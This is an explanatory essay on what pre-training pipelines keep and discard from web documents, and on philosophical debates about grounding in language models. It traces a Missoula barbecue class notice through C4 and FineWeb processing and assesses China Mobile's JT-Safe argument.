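# Real-world grounding in the text that language models are pre-trained on

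## What happens to a document before a model is trained on it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train such a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a training algorithm adjusts the model to predict each token in a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens long, from the tokens before it. Most of this text comes from web pages, and much of the rest comes from books, news articles, scientific papers and computer code.

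Someone wrote each of those documents at a particular time and place, for some reader, but the model usually gets only the words. Researchers call what is missing grounding, meaning a connection between words or documents and the things, events or circumstances they concern. A 2025 technical report from China Mobile, the Chinese telecommunications company, argued that pre-training limits what models learn by treating a document as a sequence of tokens and not as part of the world. Judging that argument requires knowing something about what developers discard when they turn web pages into training data, and what they store but never feed to the model.

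A notice about a barbecue class in Missoula, Montana, is a convenient page to follow because its stored record and several copies of the page are public.

### The stored record

The notice is a record in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which many developers have used for pre-training. Its makers filtered a single snapshot of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web that anyone can download (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). AllenAI's *Dataset Card for C4* shows the record, which has three fields, as an example.

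| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| url | An address on the site of KLYQ, a Montana radio station, ending in the words of the headline |
| text | The headline and three paragraphs, about 130 words |
| timestamp | 2019-04-25T12:57:54Z |

The text advertises a beginners' class with a barbecue champion, Tony Balay, on "Thursday, September 22nd", for $35 per person, but doesn't give the year. The record has no field for an author, publisher or publication date.

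The timestamp records only when Common Crawl's software fetched the page, so it doesn't give the year of the class. A University of Montana notice of the surrounding barbecue festival lists the same class, with the same teacher, for Thursday 22 September, and the notice's URL contains "f16", presumably for fall 2016. 22 September was a Thursday in 2016 but a Sunday in 2019, the year of the timestamp. So the only date in the record is about two years and seven months later than the event.

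Gaps like this are common because most of the pages Common Crawl fetches are ones it has fetched before. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages, of which 479 million were at addresses new to the archive, so more than three quarters were return visits. The crawler also estimates how fast each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that stay the same (Common Crawl, 2026). A crawl date therefore gives only the latest date a text could have been written.

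Some things never enter the archive. Nagel (2022) gave YouTube as an example in a mailing-list discussion, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* Common Crawl stores the HTML of a video's page, including its few words and links, but not the video. The barbecue notice has a smaller omission of the same kind. Newstalk KGVO's copy, *Beginners BBQ Class Taking Place in Missoula!*, opens with a stock photograph of grilling, but the page's HTML contains only the photograph's address. Crawlers also don't collect information that was never on the page, such as who asked the station to post the notice or whether anyone came.

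Common Crawl publishes each crawl in several forms, and much of what it archives is left out of the plain-text files. The raw files hold the complete HTML and came to 82.68 tebibytes in June 2026, after compression. Separate metadata files, at 13.87 tebibytes, hold page titles, links and the "meta" tags in which some publishers record an author or a publication date. The plain-text files came to 5.69 tebibytes. Common Crawl describes their format as a short header with the address and crawl date, followed by the text. Developers who want the missing context can find some of it in the other files. The archive is still growing, and Common Crawl released another 2.2 billion pages in November 2026.

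C4 stores each page's web address and crawl time alongside its text, but a model in ordinary pre-training receives only the text. Newer datasets are arranged the same way. For example, a row from a July 2025 crawl in Hugging Face's *Ultra FineWeb L1* has the text in one column and the address and crawl date in another, called "meta". Developers choose to leave this information out and can restore the address by adding it before the text, but they can't restore a page's photographs or videos in this way.

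### From HTML to plain text

The C4 dataset starts from Common Crawl's ready-made plain text. Other dataset developers start from the HTML and run their own extractor, a program that separates the main text from menus, advertisements and styling. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, did this for FineWeb because it judged the ready-made text poor material for pre-training.

Extraction removes layout, images and the targets of links. KMPT's copy of the notice *Beginners BBQ Class Taking Place in Missoula!* ends with an instruction to click for more information. C4's record, taken from KLYQ's page, lacks that instruction. Either KLYQ never printed it or some step of the pipeline dropped it. It would have been of little use anyway, because plain text would keep the words "click here" without the link's address.

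*The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, presents FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The example record in their *FineWeb Datasheet* begins "This is basically a peanut flavoured cream" and goes on to praise the result without naming the dish. On the original page, a title or picture presumably showed readers what "this" was. In the record, the name appears only in the URL, which contains "peanut-butter-and-jam-creme-brulee", so a model trained only on the text would miss it. The datasheet correctly defines the "date" field as the crawl date.

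How much of a web page survives depends on which program extracts its text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors, resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, on the same raw pages and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. Tables were damaged most. In the samples the team inspected, jusText generally deleted them, trafilatura converted them to a marked-up form but sometimes lost the contents of cells, and resiliparse separated the cells with spaces but sometimes ran columns together. The team then trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture that was one-fifth pages with tables and tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The models scored 11.9 with resiliparse, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. The three extractors came out about even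 on general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the difference.

Cleaning can also remove headings or their formatting. To clear away menus and other debris, C4's developers "only retained lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark". This also removed most headings, which usually have no closing punctuation. The barbecue notice kept its headline because it ended in an exclamation mark. For Llama 3, Meta's developers removed only the symbols of Markdown, a notation in which hash signs mark headings and asterisks mark emphasis, after finding that Markdown hurt a model trained mainly on web text. Their rule removes a heading's hash signs but keeps its words.

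*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, measures structural markup in thirteen public corpora. Freeburg cut long documents into windows of 8,192 tokens and calculated the share of windows with no Markdown headings, list markers, horizontal rules or blockquote markers. The share was 88.9% in C4 and 60.3% in FineWeb, but only 15.3% in a part of Dolma 3 made up of PDFs that a vision model had converted to text. A third of those PDFs contained Markdown headings, compared with roughly one in a thousand documents in FineWeb.

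Freeburg's re-measurement put the PDF figure at 0.271, still the lowest in the survey, and the check on C4 used only 23 windows because few web pages are that long. A high share also means different things in different corpora. An untouched novel has clean windows because its author wrote long chapters, while C4 has them partly because a filter deleted the headings. Nine converter configurations, run on 50 documents with known headings, marked slightly less structure on prose than the originals contained, although Freeburg had expected the newer converters to invent structure where the author had put none. None of the nine used a vision model, so the test does not settle whether conversion added structure to the PDF collection.

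### Filters and duplicates

After extraction, developers discard most of the text. C4's filters removed, among other things, any page that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. AllenAI's uncleaned version of the English data has 1.06 billion training pages, compared with 365 million in the standard version. The obscenity list accounts for about 28 million of the difference.

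Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, describe how they filtered web pages for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They kept a page only if it had between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". They also removed repetitive pages and pages that were mostly bullet points. The barbecue notice would pass these tests easily. Later filters are stricter. Hewitt and Deas, in *Pretraining*, lecture notes from Columbia University, report that the DataComp-LM project removed nearly 99% of its starting documents. In its last step, a classifier kept the pages that most resembled a mixture of simple explanations from Reddit and synthetic chatbot answers.

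Filters evaluate each page separately, so they can keep an article and discard a reply to it on another site. If they keep both, the two enter the dataset as unconnected items. Depending on the extractor, comments on the article's own page may stay, but as part of the same stream of text. The datasheet for Gopher's training data states, "There are no relationships between the different documents in each subset." It describes each item as a sequence of bytes that encodes a document's text, and it answers "No" to the standard question of whether any information is missing from individual items. That answer is correct if a document is just its text, but the China Mobile argument starts from the opposite premise.

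Next comes the removal of duplicates. At least three radio stations posted the barbecue notice, nearly word for word. For Gopher, Rae and colleagues compared the runs of 13 words that documents contain. They used MinHash, an algorithm that estimates the overlap from a short numerical signature of each document, which is much cheaper than comparing the full lists. Where two documents had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 (the runs they share, divided by all the runs that occur in either), the team deleted one of the two at random. FineWeb's makers also used MinHash, with runs of five words. For two documents with similarity *s*, their version detects the match with probability

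1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and to 98.8% at 0.85. KMPT's copy of the notice, with its extra closing sentence, has a similarity of about 0.94 to the text in C4, so this procedure would almost certainly catch it.

Deduplication leaves one copy of a text and no record that there were others. This hardly matters for text about a barbecue class. But the number of people who chose to repeat a rumour, a press release or a well-known speech is a fact about its place in the world, and deduplication removes it. The number of copies can be kept, and one dataset on Hugging Face stores it in a column beside the text, though again not in the text itself.

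FineWeb retains some of the repetition in Common Crawl. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that Common Crawl fetched in twenty snapshots can appear twenty times. When they tried keeping only one document per address across the whole collection, 71.5% of the tokens disappeared, and the models they trained on the remainder did worse. The repetition that remains in the training data reflects the crawler's schedule at least as much as anything people did.

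### Tokens and windows

A tokenizer now turns the text into a list of integers, each standing for one entry in a fixed vocabulary. Gopher's vocabulary had 32,000 entries, with single bytes as a fallback for anything unusual. Its tokenizer also normalized characters before splitting the text, which lost a little information by turning superscript exponents into ordinary characters. Rae and colleagues recommended against normalizing text this way in future. The tokenizer averaged 4.41 bytes per token on C4, and at that rate the barbecue notice comes to about 170 tokens.

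A model trains on windows of fixed length. Gopher's window was 2,048 tokens, twelve times the length of the notice. To fill each window, developers join documents together, with a separator token between them, and cut the result into window-length pieces. This is called packing. The alternative, padding, fills the remaining space with blanks, which wastes computing power. Rae and colleagues describe their version of packing in detail.

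1. Pick a document at random from one of the collections.
2. Cut out a stretch of at most 30,720 bytes, which is 15 bytes for each token in the window.
3. Convert the stretch to tokens and add a marker at its start and another at its end.
4. Join ten such stretches.
5. Slice the result into windows of 2,048 tokens and discard any remainder.

They then mixed windows from the different collections in fixed proportions and shuffled them.

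The barbecue notice stays whole in this step unless a cut falls across it. The average book in Gopher's data, however, had 120,000 tokens, or about half a million bytes, so one stretch covers only about 6% of it. Rae and colleagues chose the starting point by a rule that favours the opening of a document, because a purely random start would almost never include the first token. Even so, by their figures, only about 1.5% of the stretches from an average book begin at its first byte, where the title page would be. In nearly all the others, the model gets prose from somewhere in the middle, with no indication of which book it is or when it was written.

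Packing also puts documents that are often unrelated next to each other. The notice may follow a page about mahjong and precede half a court judgment, although some researchers have tried grouping related documents instead. Developers can add a mask that stops the model from using one document to predict the next, but many leave it out. Freeburg quotes the Llama 3 developers, who found that such a mask had "limited impact" in standard pre-training but mattered for very long sequences, and notes that DeepSeek-V3 trained without one. Training windows have grown somewhat but remain short. In the four recent model families that Freeburg checked, over 95% of pre-training tokens were processed in windows of 8,192 tokens or fewer.

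### The training objective

What the training algorithm does with each window fits on one line:

L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ), summed over t = 1, …, n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in the window, n is their number, and t is a position in the window. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ) is the probability that a model with those parameters assigns to the actual token at position t, given all the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss, L, a positive number that shrinks as the predictions improve. Training adjusts θ, window after window, to reduce L. The product of the individual probabilities is the probability of the entire sequence, so a lower loss means that the model assigns the whole text a higher probability.

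Every symbol in the formula refers either to the model or to tokens in the window. An author, an address or a date can affect the result only if it appears among the x's. In the barbecue notice, the model must predict the number that follows "Thursday, September". If the window had already given the year as 2016, the model could narrow the choice to the five Thursdays of that month. Without the year, any day of the month is possible, so the loss is higher.

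Researchers usually report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A base model is one that has finished pre-training but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Loss masking means leaving chosen tokens out of the sum, so that the model receives them as input but is not trained to predict them. Padding is the most obvious example, since a model has no need to predict blanks, but a developer can also mask an address or a date. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to find out what information they contain. For example, researchers could use a probe to test whether the activations over an undated notice reveal its year.

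Freeburg measured how headings affect a model's loss on the prose that follows them. The test used novels and works of argument in up to three versions: one with Markdown headings, one with the same headings as plain lines, and one with the headings deleted. Freeburg deleted headings only from works where they were empty labels such as "CHAPTER IV.", so that the deletion removed no content. Five base models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, then predicted the same passages in each version.

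Swapping the notation made no detectable difference to any of the five models. (The Markdown version was very slightly harder for a sixth model, which Freeburg added later, to predict.) Deleting the heading made the prose harder to predict for all of them, by between 0.00022 and 0.00058 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). This average over a long passage is tiny because the increase is concentrated at the start. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model was run on all of *Moby-Dick*, loss on the first sixteen tokens after a deleted heading rose by 0.0335 nats per byte, which raises perplexity by about 14% at about four bytes per token. The difference had disappeared after about a thousand tokens.

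These models had all trained on text with headings. A model trained without them might learn to recognise a new chapter from the prose alone, but nobody has yet tested this. The existing models could do without the symbol that Llama 3's developers removed, but C4's punctuation rule removed the whole heading line, even though the heading helped them predict the text that followed.

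## What does it mean to say that training text lacks grounding?

A notice that has lost its year, or a recipe that has lost its name, looks like a small engineering fault. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *JT-Safe*, the China Mobile report, argue that pre-training has a more general fault, of which such gaps would be examples. They make the case in pieces across the report. In order, it runs:

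1. People write documents for particular purposes, at particular times and places, and the documents then play a part in the world.
2. Pre-training keeps a document's tokens and drops these circumstances.
3. The circumstances affect what the text contains, so a model without them is less certain of the next token than it could be.
4. Uncertainty in pre-training is one source of the false and unsafe answers that models later give.
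5. Developers who restore the circumstances will therefore get a model that learns more from its text and gives more trustworthy answers.

Feng and colleagues complain that pre-training does not treat a document as representing "an organic part of the world", which "limits the potential of the data". They don't define "organic", and the phrase conflates two ideas. A document can represent a part of the world, as the barbecue notice describes a class in Missoula, but it can also be a part of the world, as the notice was for anyone deciding whether to sign up. The numbered argument is only about the second idea, but the word "grounding" comes from a long debate about how words represent the world.

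### How strong is the argument?

Few people would dispute premise 1 for human-written text. Premise 2 is mostly true, although many documents include some of their context (their author, date, place, publisher, audience and purpose). The barbecue notice, for example, still included the weekday and the teacher's name.

Information theory supports premise 3 but also limits it. Write X for a document's text and C for its context. H(X), the entropy of the text, is the lowest total loss that any predictor could average on such documents, and H(X | C) is the same quantity for a predictor that also receives the context. The difference is the mutual information, I(X; C):

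H(X) − H(X | C) = I(X; C), where 0 ≤ I(X; C) ≤ H(C)

The saving can't be negative, so accurate context never hurts an ideal predictor on average. It also can't exceed H(C), which measures how uncertain the context was beforehand. If a page is equally likely to come from any of 25 years, H(C) is ln 25, or about 3.2 nats. Over the 170 or so tokens of the barbecue notice, knowing the year could save at most 0.019 nats per token, which would lower perplexity by less than 2%. A full web address is harder to guess than a year and could save more. Real models are also far from ideal, and a date might help one learn faster or keep conflicting facts apart even where this limit is low. The inequality doesn't cover those effects, so testing for them requires experiments.

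Premise 4 holds for only some errors. Feng and colleagues rely here on an OpenAI analysis of why models make things up. As they summarise it, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will be about 20% uncertain of a given person's birthday. But a web page's publication date would do little to help a model produce a birthday that appeared once in training and was not retained. Their other example suits the argument better. Pages from different years name different people as the "incumbent president", and the dates of those pages remove the apparent contradiction. Context should therefore help most with facts that change over time or that sources dispute.

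The report also presents the lack of grounding as already known, but the one paper it cites for this, *RLP* by Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), doesn't support the claim that training documents lack context. *RLP* proposes that a model write out a short line of reasoning before it predicts a token, and rewards the reasoning by how much it raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The introduction does say that current pre-training limits a model's ability to "ground language in world knowledge", but the paper blames the training objective for this. Its method adds no information about where any document came from, and is tested on mathematics and science questions.

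### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, when much of AI research still consisted of writing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his illustration. A learner who knows no language receives a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The learner can look up one string of characters, find another, look that up, and go on indefinitely without reaching anything but more characters. Harnad thought that symbolic programs were in the same position, and that any meaning in their output comes from the people who read it.

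Harnad's solution was to tie symbols to the senses. Some internal representations would preserve the shape of what a sensor had picked up, and others would keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. The symbol for "horse" would then connect to whatever sets horses apart in the sensory record. Connecting words to perception or bodily action in this way is called sensorimotor grounding. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that it only moves the problem from the word to the image. A link between a word and a stored image connects two representations, and the image's connection to horses still needs explaining. If the image resembles a horse, then it is the resemblance that connects the image to the world, rather than the link between word and image.

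They want an account of referential grounding instead, the relation by which a word or an internal representation is about a particular thing in the world. Language models need such an account as much as Harnad's symbolic programs did. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. These patterns of use make the vectors less arbitrary than dictionary entries, but the vectors still seem to relate only to one another.

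Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known case that text alone can't supply the missing connection. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Their claim had already set off a long argument on Twitter in 2018, as *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, recounts. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that a speaker wants to get across. In their notation:

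M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which someone can use e to convey i. A listener gets from e to i in two steps. The language supplies a conventional meaning for the expression, and the listener then works out the intent from that meaning and from what they know of the situation and the speaker.

To show what form leaves out, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

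Small talk goes well, because A expects only a coherent reply. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because A assumes that whoever writes English means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

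The story's prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions about things like coconut catapults. One reason may be that the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas language models learn from web text that describes coconuts, ropes and bears in thousands of different ways. In their own version of the story, Coelho Mollo and Millière assume that the castaways never notice the switch. This change does not affect Bender and Koller's other claim, because on their view a system could give perfect answers and still have learned only the pattern that people's intentions leave in text.

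Coelho Mollo and Millière counter that the pattern is itself a connection to the world. People write about dogs and elections because they have met dogs and voted in elections, so text carries information about both. In a 2026 blog post on their paper, they add that people also rely on indirect connections. Almost everyone who can talk about quarks or ancient cities learned of them from books, diagrams and other people. They grant that a language model differs from any animal in depending entirely on intermediaries.

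The octopus example doesn't support the JT-Safe argument well, because the octopus already has a lot of document context. It can tell which island a message comes from, when the message arrived and what it answers. By Bender and Koller's reasoning, more such records would only give it more form. If a developer writes "advertisement, Missoula, 2016" above the barbecue notice, the model receives a few more tokens, and someone who doubts that it can learn what "barbecue" refers to will have the same doubt about "Missoula".

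Yet their account also explains why context matters to a reader. They borrow an example from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone "to do a Napoleon for the camera". This means putting a hand inside one's coat, which a listener can't learn from a dictionary and has to work out from the situation, starting from what the words ordinarily mean. Document context similarly helps a reader get from the conventional meaning of a text to what its author was doing with it, but it doesn't supply the conventional meaning.

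### Would more experience help?

Many researchers have concluded that models need more than text. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk et al., 2020) describes five widening "world scopes" from which a system might learn: curated collections of text, text from the whole internet, perception, physical action, and social interaction. The paper argues that each scope gives access to aspects of meaning that narrower ones leave out. A model trained only on web text is in the second scope.

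Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a thought experiment that bears on the third and fourth levels. They imagine that millions of people wear an implant from birth, the sensorigraph, that records everything they perceive and every movement they make. A neural network then trains on the recordings much as a language model trains on text, by predicting the next few seconds from what came before. The network would link the word "dog" to barking, fur and the motion of throwing a stick, so its sensorimotor grounding would be about as good as possible. But it would still be learning to continue records of other people's encounters with dogs, so if the octopus's position rules out reference, the network's position does too.

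The example shows that perception and reference are different, but perception can still be useful. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, and call this a difference of degree. The JT-Safe argument is also about degree, since it concerns how much information the training data contains.

They take a similar view of robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into simple actions that a robot can carry out, but nobody trains the language model on whether the actions succeed, so they think the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's internal states are about. In their blog post they treat newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, differently, because the training of those systems links perception, action and success. They therefore reply to Bisk and colleagues that a model can do without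 a body, and that having one helps only if training makes use of it.

The fifth level, social interaction, is closest to Feng and colleagues' concern, since they start from the fact that people write in order to do things. But training a model on text labelled as customer service is very different from having it take part in customer service exchanges.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers have meant by "grounding". The examples here use the name of the town in the barbecue notice.

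| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state, and the thing it is about | "Missoula" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word, and perception or action | "Missoula" and the sight of its streets |
| Relational | A word, and other words | "Missoula" and "Montana" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | A caller and a radio host check that they mean the same town |
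| Epistemic | A word, and a store of knowledge | "Missoula" and its entry in a gazetteer |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem, because the other four either connect representations to further representations or assume that some representations already have meaning. A gazetteer entry, for example, is more text, and two speakers can agree on what they mean by a name only if each already means something by it. Relational grounding is also insufficient because indefinitely many networks of words could be equally coherent, so something outside the network has to make one of them fit the actual world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects their conclusions about language models but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters here.

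None of the five is a connection between a document and the circumstances that produced it. Feng and colleagues' labels partly resemble communicative grounding, because they record what an author was trying to do, and epistemic grounding, because they attach stored information to a text. The phrase "world knowledge" in the paper by Hatamizadeh and colleagues is closest to epistemic grounding. This may explain the citation error, since both teams use the language of grounding in the world but have different aims. Hatamizadeh and colleagues want a model to make better use of its stored knowledge when it processes text, while Feng and colleagues want it to have information about where the text came from.

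### Can a model trained on text refer to anything?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model trained on text can be grounded, and they set two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because it carries that information.

The condition about selection allows for error. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it wasn't selected to signal it. Evolution favoured certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so a cell that fires where there is no edge has failed to do what it was selected for. Philosophers call these theories teleosemantic because they derive a state's meaning from its function.

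If human writing passes on information about the world, a language model can meet the information condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that it can also meet the selection condition, and the easier one concerns training after pre-training. Developers typically have people compare a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. When factual accuracy is one of the criteria, this training favours internal states that help to produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The states only need to have the function of tracking the facts, which they can have even if the model is sometimes wrong, just as an edge-detecting cell keeps its function when it misfires.

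Grindrod, another philosopher, finds it odd that a comparatively minor step at the end of training should decide whether a model's words are about anything, given that pre-training produces most of what is impressive about the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't settle the question, because very simple organisms can have states that are about something and a very capable system might have none.

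Cojocariu raises an objection that is harder to answer. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that feed and flee. A frog that snaps at a pebble goes hungry, whereas a language model that produces a falsehood is penalised in training only if a rater notices. The model therefore only inherits its connection to the world from the raters. Human judgement can't be the whole difficulty, though. A sniffer dog learns to signal explosives because a handler rewards it, and few people would deny that its signal is about explosives. But the dog also smells the explosive, and a model that works only with text has no such contact with what it describes. The earlier point about quarks and ancient cities doesn't fully answer this, because people who learn about quarks from books have had direct contact with many other things.

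Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from human preferences succeeds, it applies to a finished assistant and not to a base model, so it has little bearing on pre-training text. Their other argument, which they put forward more tentatively, is more relevant. Each state of the world can be described in a vast number of ways. Thousands of pages imply, in different words, that Missoula is in Montana. A model could memorise each wording separately, but it would need far less capacity to represent the fact once and use it to predict them all. Training rewards good prediction from limited capacity, so it should favour internal states that track the states of the world that the text describes. The best evidence comes from small models trained on the moves of a board game, where strict rules determine what can come next. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen with ordinary text only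 in limited domains.

The same reasoning is a problem for Feng and colleagues. A text's date, place and author also shape its wording. If pre-training favours states that track hidden causes, it should favour states that track these too, at least where the wording reveals them. A model might then recover much of the context that its developers discarded, and premise 3 would matter less than it first appears.

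Others reject the whole approach. One reader commented on the blog post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Another asked how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller, whose internal states people also select because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, since they never claim that models understand anything. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding.

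Referential grounding may not help the JT-Safe argument, because Feng and colleagues make a claim about performance. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained one exactly. The two models would give identical answers to every question, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account only the trained model's states refer to things, because the other model has no history of selection. A model can therefore lack referential grounding, as they define it, without performing any worse, and no benchmark score could show that it does.

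### Words and things, documents and circumstances

Two different connections are therefore in play. One joins words to the things they are about, and the other joins documents to the circumstances that produced them. A model could have either without the other, as an invented sentence from a radio station's website shows:

> The president will speak in Missoula on Thursday.

Suppose a model has referential grounding, by whatever route, so that its internal states are about the city of Missoula and the office of president. If the sentence about the president coming to Missoula on Thursday is undated, the model still can't tell which president or which Thursday is meant, because it lacks document context.

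A model can have document context without any of its words being connected to things. Suppose that Bender and Koller are right about a second model, and none of its states are about anything, but its developers have put "September 2016" and the station's address in front of the sentence. From other text with similar dates, this model can learn that "president" goes with "Obama" and which days of that month were Thursdays. It can then predict the rest of the page better than a model without the date, even though "Obama" is only a string to it.

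The separation isn't complete, because the circumstances of writing help to determine what some expressions refer to. "The president" refers to different people in different years, whereas "Missoula" refers to the same city whenever someone writes it. The circumstances help only if they are recorded correctly. A developer who relied on a 2019 crawl date, like the barbecue notice's, for a page written in 2016 would take the sentence about the president to be about Donald Trump instead of Barack Obama.

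The JT-Safe argument depends only on the connection between documents and their circumstances, so Feng and colleagues could be right or wrong whether or not language models refer to anything. For the argument to hold, the context must contain information that a model can't easily work out from the text, and training with that context must leave the model better at answering questions that arrive without labels.

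## Can a model learn about the world from text alone?

The more a model can work out from words alone, the less it needs the labels that Feng and colleagues want to add. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that limited capacity favours tracking what lies behind the text. For example, each text in a collection might describe a walk through a city of square blocks, listing ten one-block moves north, south, east or west and then the distance home. There are more than a million such walks. A model could memorise the distance for every walk, but it would do just as well by tracking two numbers, how far east and how far north the walker has gone. It would then also be right about walks that were missing from its training data.

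The same reasoning applies to text in general. Write w for the state of affairs behind a text, such as the walker's position, the geography of Montana or the year in which somebody wrote the page. The correct probability for the next token is then

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ p(w | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p(xₜ | w, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every possible w

The first factor on the right is the probability of each state of affairs, given the text so far. The second is the probability that the text would continue with token xₜ if that state of affairs were real. A model minimises its loss when its predictions match the left-hand side. It can do this by inferring the state of affairs behind the text and predicting from that, as the right-hand side describes. But the equation constrains only the predictions, and a large enough table of memorised continuations would produce the same ones. Training therefore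 favours a model of causes only where the causes are simpler to represent than the text they produce.

There is also a limit that no amount of text can remove. Suppose two possible worlds, w₁ and w₂, give every text the same probability. By Bayes' theorem,

p(w₁ | x) / p(w₂ | x) = p(w₁) / p(w₂)

for every text x, so reading never shifts the odds between them. One such pair is this world and its mirror image, reversed down to the laws of physics, in which people write exactly the same books. What they call the left hand is on the other side, but nothing in their libraries would reveal it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a theoretical analysis of next-token prediction, allows for limits of this kind. It treats text as the product of hidden concepts and asks whether a model can recover them "up to an equivalence class", which means that it counts certain different descriptions of the concepts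 as the same.

### What assertions reveal

Besides the octopus, Bender and Koller described a second thought experiment, in which a system must learn a programming language from source code without seeing what any program does. One reply, which they considered themselves, is that code often contains evidence of what it does. Programmers write unit tests, short checks with lines such as "assert x == 3", and they generally expect these assertions to pass. Ordinary sentences can provide similar evidence, as when someone writes "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

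Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from such evidence. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, which is the text on either side of it. They then give the learner an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question of this form:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

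The learner can query the oracle about any two expressions in any context, any number of times, provided that it eventually stops. It must then produce a representation of each expression. A second program, without access to the oracle, must determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. The standard is modest in one way, because a learner can meet it without connecting "4" to any group of four things.

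Their first theorem is that emulation is always possible if a language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is like this, because "2+6" is 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle on whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the list becomes the expression's representation, so "2+6" and "4+4" get the same number. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself.

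The second theorem concerns a family of languages based on Python. Each program sets a number n, defines a function leq() that checks whether n is less than M, and prints either leq() or True. M is the same in every program of a given language, but the learner doesn't know it, and it may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked whether leq() and True have the same value for many choices of n up to 1,000, and the answer was always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The answers so far are the same in both cases, so the learner builds the same representations. But when n is 1,001, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. Asking about larger numbers doesn't solve the problem, because M could still be one more than the largest number asked about. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, because anyone who knows it can easily run every program.

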